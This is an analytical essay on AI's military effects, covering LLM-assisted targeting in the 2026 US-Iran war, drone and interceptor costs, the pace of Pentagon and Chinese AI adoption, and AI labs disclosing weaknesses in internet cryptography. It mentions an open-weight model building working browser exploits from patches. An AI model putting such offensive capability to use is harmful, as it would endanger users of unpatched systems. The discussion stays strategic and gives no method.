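A three-month AI lead is most dangerous where an army can use a new model almost at once. This is most likely in hacking, codebreaking and planning, and much less likely in anything that depends on thousands of new aircraft.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States fought Iran from 28 February to 8 April 2026, and only the American side is known to have used advanced AI on a large scale. Foreign Affairs reports over 13,000 American strikes, or about 330 a day. Language models in the Maven system helped staff decide which targets to attack first and which aircraft and weapons to send, often while bombers were already in the air. Scharre thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models on a battlefield.

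No one can tell from the war how much AI contributed, because the United States would have dominated the sky without it. A fair test would compare the number and accuracy of strikes with those of a similar campaign planned without AI. AI probably made the bombing faster, but the bombing did not achieve the American government's aims. In June Iran's rulers were still in power and blocking the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. By July, Foreign Affairs' *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026) described Iran as the side that seemed to have come out ahead.

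Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members, hit several radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. One was an E-3, a $300 million radar plane. Its loss left the United States with 15 E-3s and no replacement for years.

Its drones also forced the defenders into expensive choices. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, while estimates for Iran's Shahed drone range from $7,000 to $35,000. The table compares the cost of 1,000 Shaheds with the cost of shooting them all down, assuming one interceptor per drone.

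| | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Shahed drones | $7 million to $35 million |
| Merops interceptors | $15 million |
| Coyote interceptors | $125 million |
| Patriot interceptors | $4 billion |

The cost comparison makes Patriots look worse than they are. Firing a $4 million missile makes sense if the drone would otherwise have more than a one in 75 chance of destroying a $300 million aircraft. The more serious problem was the drain on supplies. Scharre says the United States used roughly half its Patriot missiles and 50% to 80% of its THAAD interceptors, which are designed to stop ballistic missiles, and will need years to replace them. Much cheaper Merops interceptors can solve the cost problem, but only for a country that has already made thousands of them.

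Scharre concludes that AI and drones are narrowing the military gap between the United States and its opponents. The war is better evidence for the effect of cheap weapons than for the effect of AI. Most drones are still flown by a remote pilot or follow a preset route, so Iran did not need good AI to make them useful. Missiles, not drones, destroyed the E-3 and struck five refuelling planes, and Iran's hold on the strait is due in large part to geography.

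His figures also leave some doubt about how well the defences worked. He calls them effective, but by his count the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 missiles and drones, only about a quarter of those Iran launched. Some of the rest may have missed or failed, or one of the counts may be incomplete.

AI could still help weaker states more in future. Many Ukrainian drones can already fly the last few hundred metres to a target on their own if jamming cuts off the pilot, and Scharre expects such features to spread to other countries and armed groups. He once thought battlefield-wide swarms were decades away, but now expects thousands of drones to coordinate their own attacks. If ordinary models can run these swarms, the swarms will be another cheap weapon for countries like Iran. But if Payne is right about the value of a slightly better algorithm, swarms will favour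 whoever has the best models and the most computing power.

### How quickly armies are adopting AI

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy is meant to speed up the organisational steps needed to turn a better AI model into a stronger force. It created a monthly board to waive internal rules that delay AI, and it requires officials who deny an authorised user's request for data to justify the refusal within seven days. About three million people in the department can now use language models on its networks, and over a million have done so.

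That is quick for an organisation of its size, but using a chatbot is a much smaller change than fighting differently. Britain was the first country to experiment with aircraft carriers, but it fell behind Japan and the United States after putting its air force in charge of naval aviation. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, likewise expects AI's effect on the balance of power to depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as technology.

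Going faster also carries risks. Annett and Giordano warn that competition can leave less time to evaluate new systems and debate how to use them, and that rules about who is accountable develop more slowly than the systems. The Pentagon has chosen to accept more of these risks than Plummer would.

China's army describes modernisation as three successive stages, in which it acquires modern weapons, connects them through information technology, and then uses AI to manage the information and automate the weapons. Xi Jinping's goal is a world-class military by mid-century. The articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed concentrate on moving supplies and on speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. One professor at a Chinese military university hopes AI will create "a new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries.

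Such articles show more about what Chinese officers hope for than about what their units can do, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. But a plan that runs to 2050 suggests that China expects adoption to take far longer than the few months by which its best models trail American ones. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, sees a similar limit for the United States and Europe, and thinks much will depend on whether they can reverse the decline of their defence industries.

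### Weaknesses in cryptography

Codebreaking could turn a lead in AI into a military advantage without building new factories. Most encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve without the key. Someone who found a fast enough way to solve one could use existing computers to forge messages and read them, including old messages they had recorded and stored.

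In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a discovery of this kind in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The newer "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and are not affected, and the companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. They had originally expected the move to take several more years.

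They did not say which algorithms were affected and will not publish their methods. The public does not know how much computing power an attack would need, whether a practical attack exists, or whether any military network is exposed. Faisal (2026) says in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, was not broken.

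The US government's warnings differed in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the findings "a significant threat" to the systems that guard sensitive information. Both notices could be right if an attack were still impractical but likely to become practical soon.

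The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research, but the agency disputes this, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The discovery is good evidence that AI can produce militarily important knowledge suddenly, but weaker evidence that one state could keep such knowledge to itself. Two companies independently found weaknesses within months, and they point out in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. A foreign laboratory six or seven months behind might find the same flaws by the middle of 2027.

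Six months could still be long enough to do serious damage, because defenders have to update every system that uses the old mathematics. Even ordinary software can be attacked before its users receive a fix. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which an open-weight model studied the fixes for flaws in the Firefox browser and built working attacks on six versions before the fixes had reached users. Each attack cost about $1,000. An army's radios, satellites and weapons are much harder to update than a browser.

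Reading an enemy's messages is also not enough to defeat them. Britain and its allies read much of Germany's coded radio traffic in the Second World War and still needed years of fighting to win. Codebreaking alone would not locate a submarine keeping radio silence, so it would probably leave a nuclear rival able to retaliate.

The American government gave up some of its possible advantage by publicly urging everyone to change systems. If it has a practical attack, it could still read the messages of states that are slow to switch. A government that made a similar discovery and kept quiet could read its rivals' messages until they switched for some other reason, and they might never find out.
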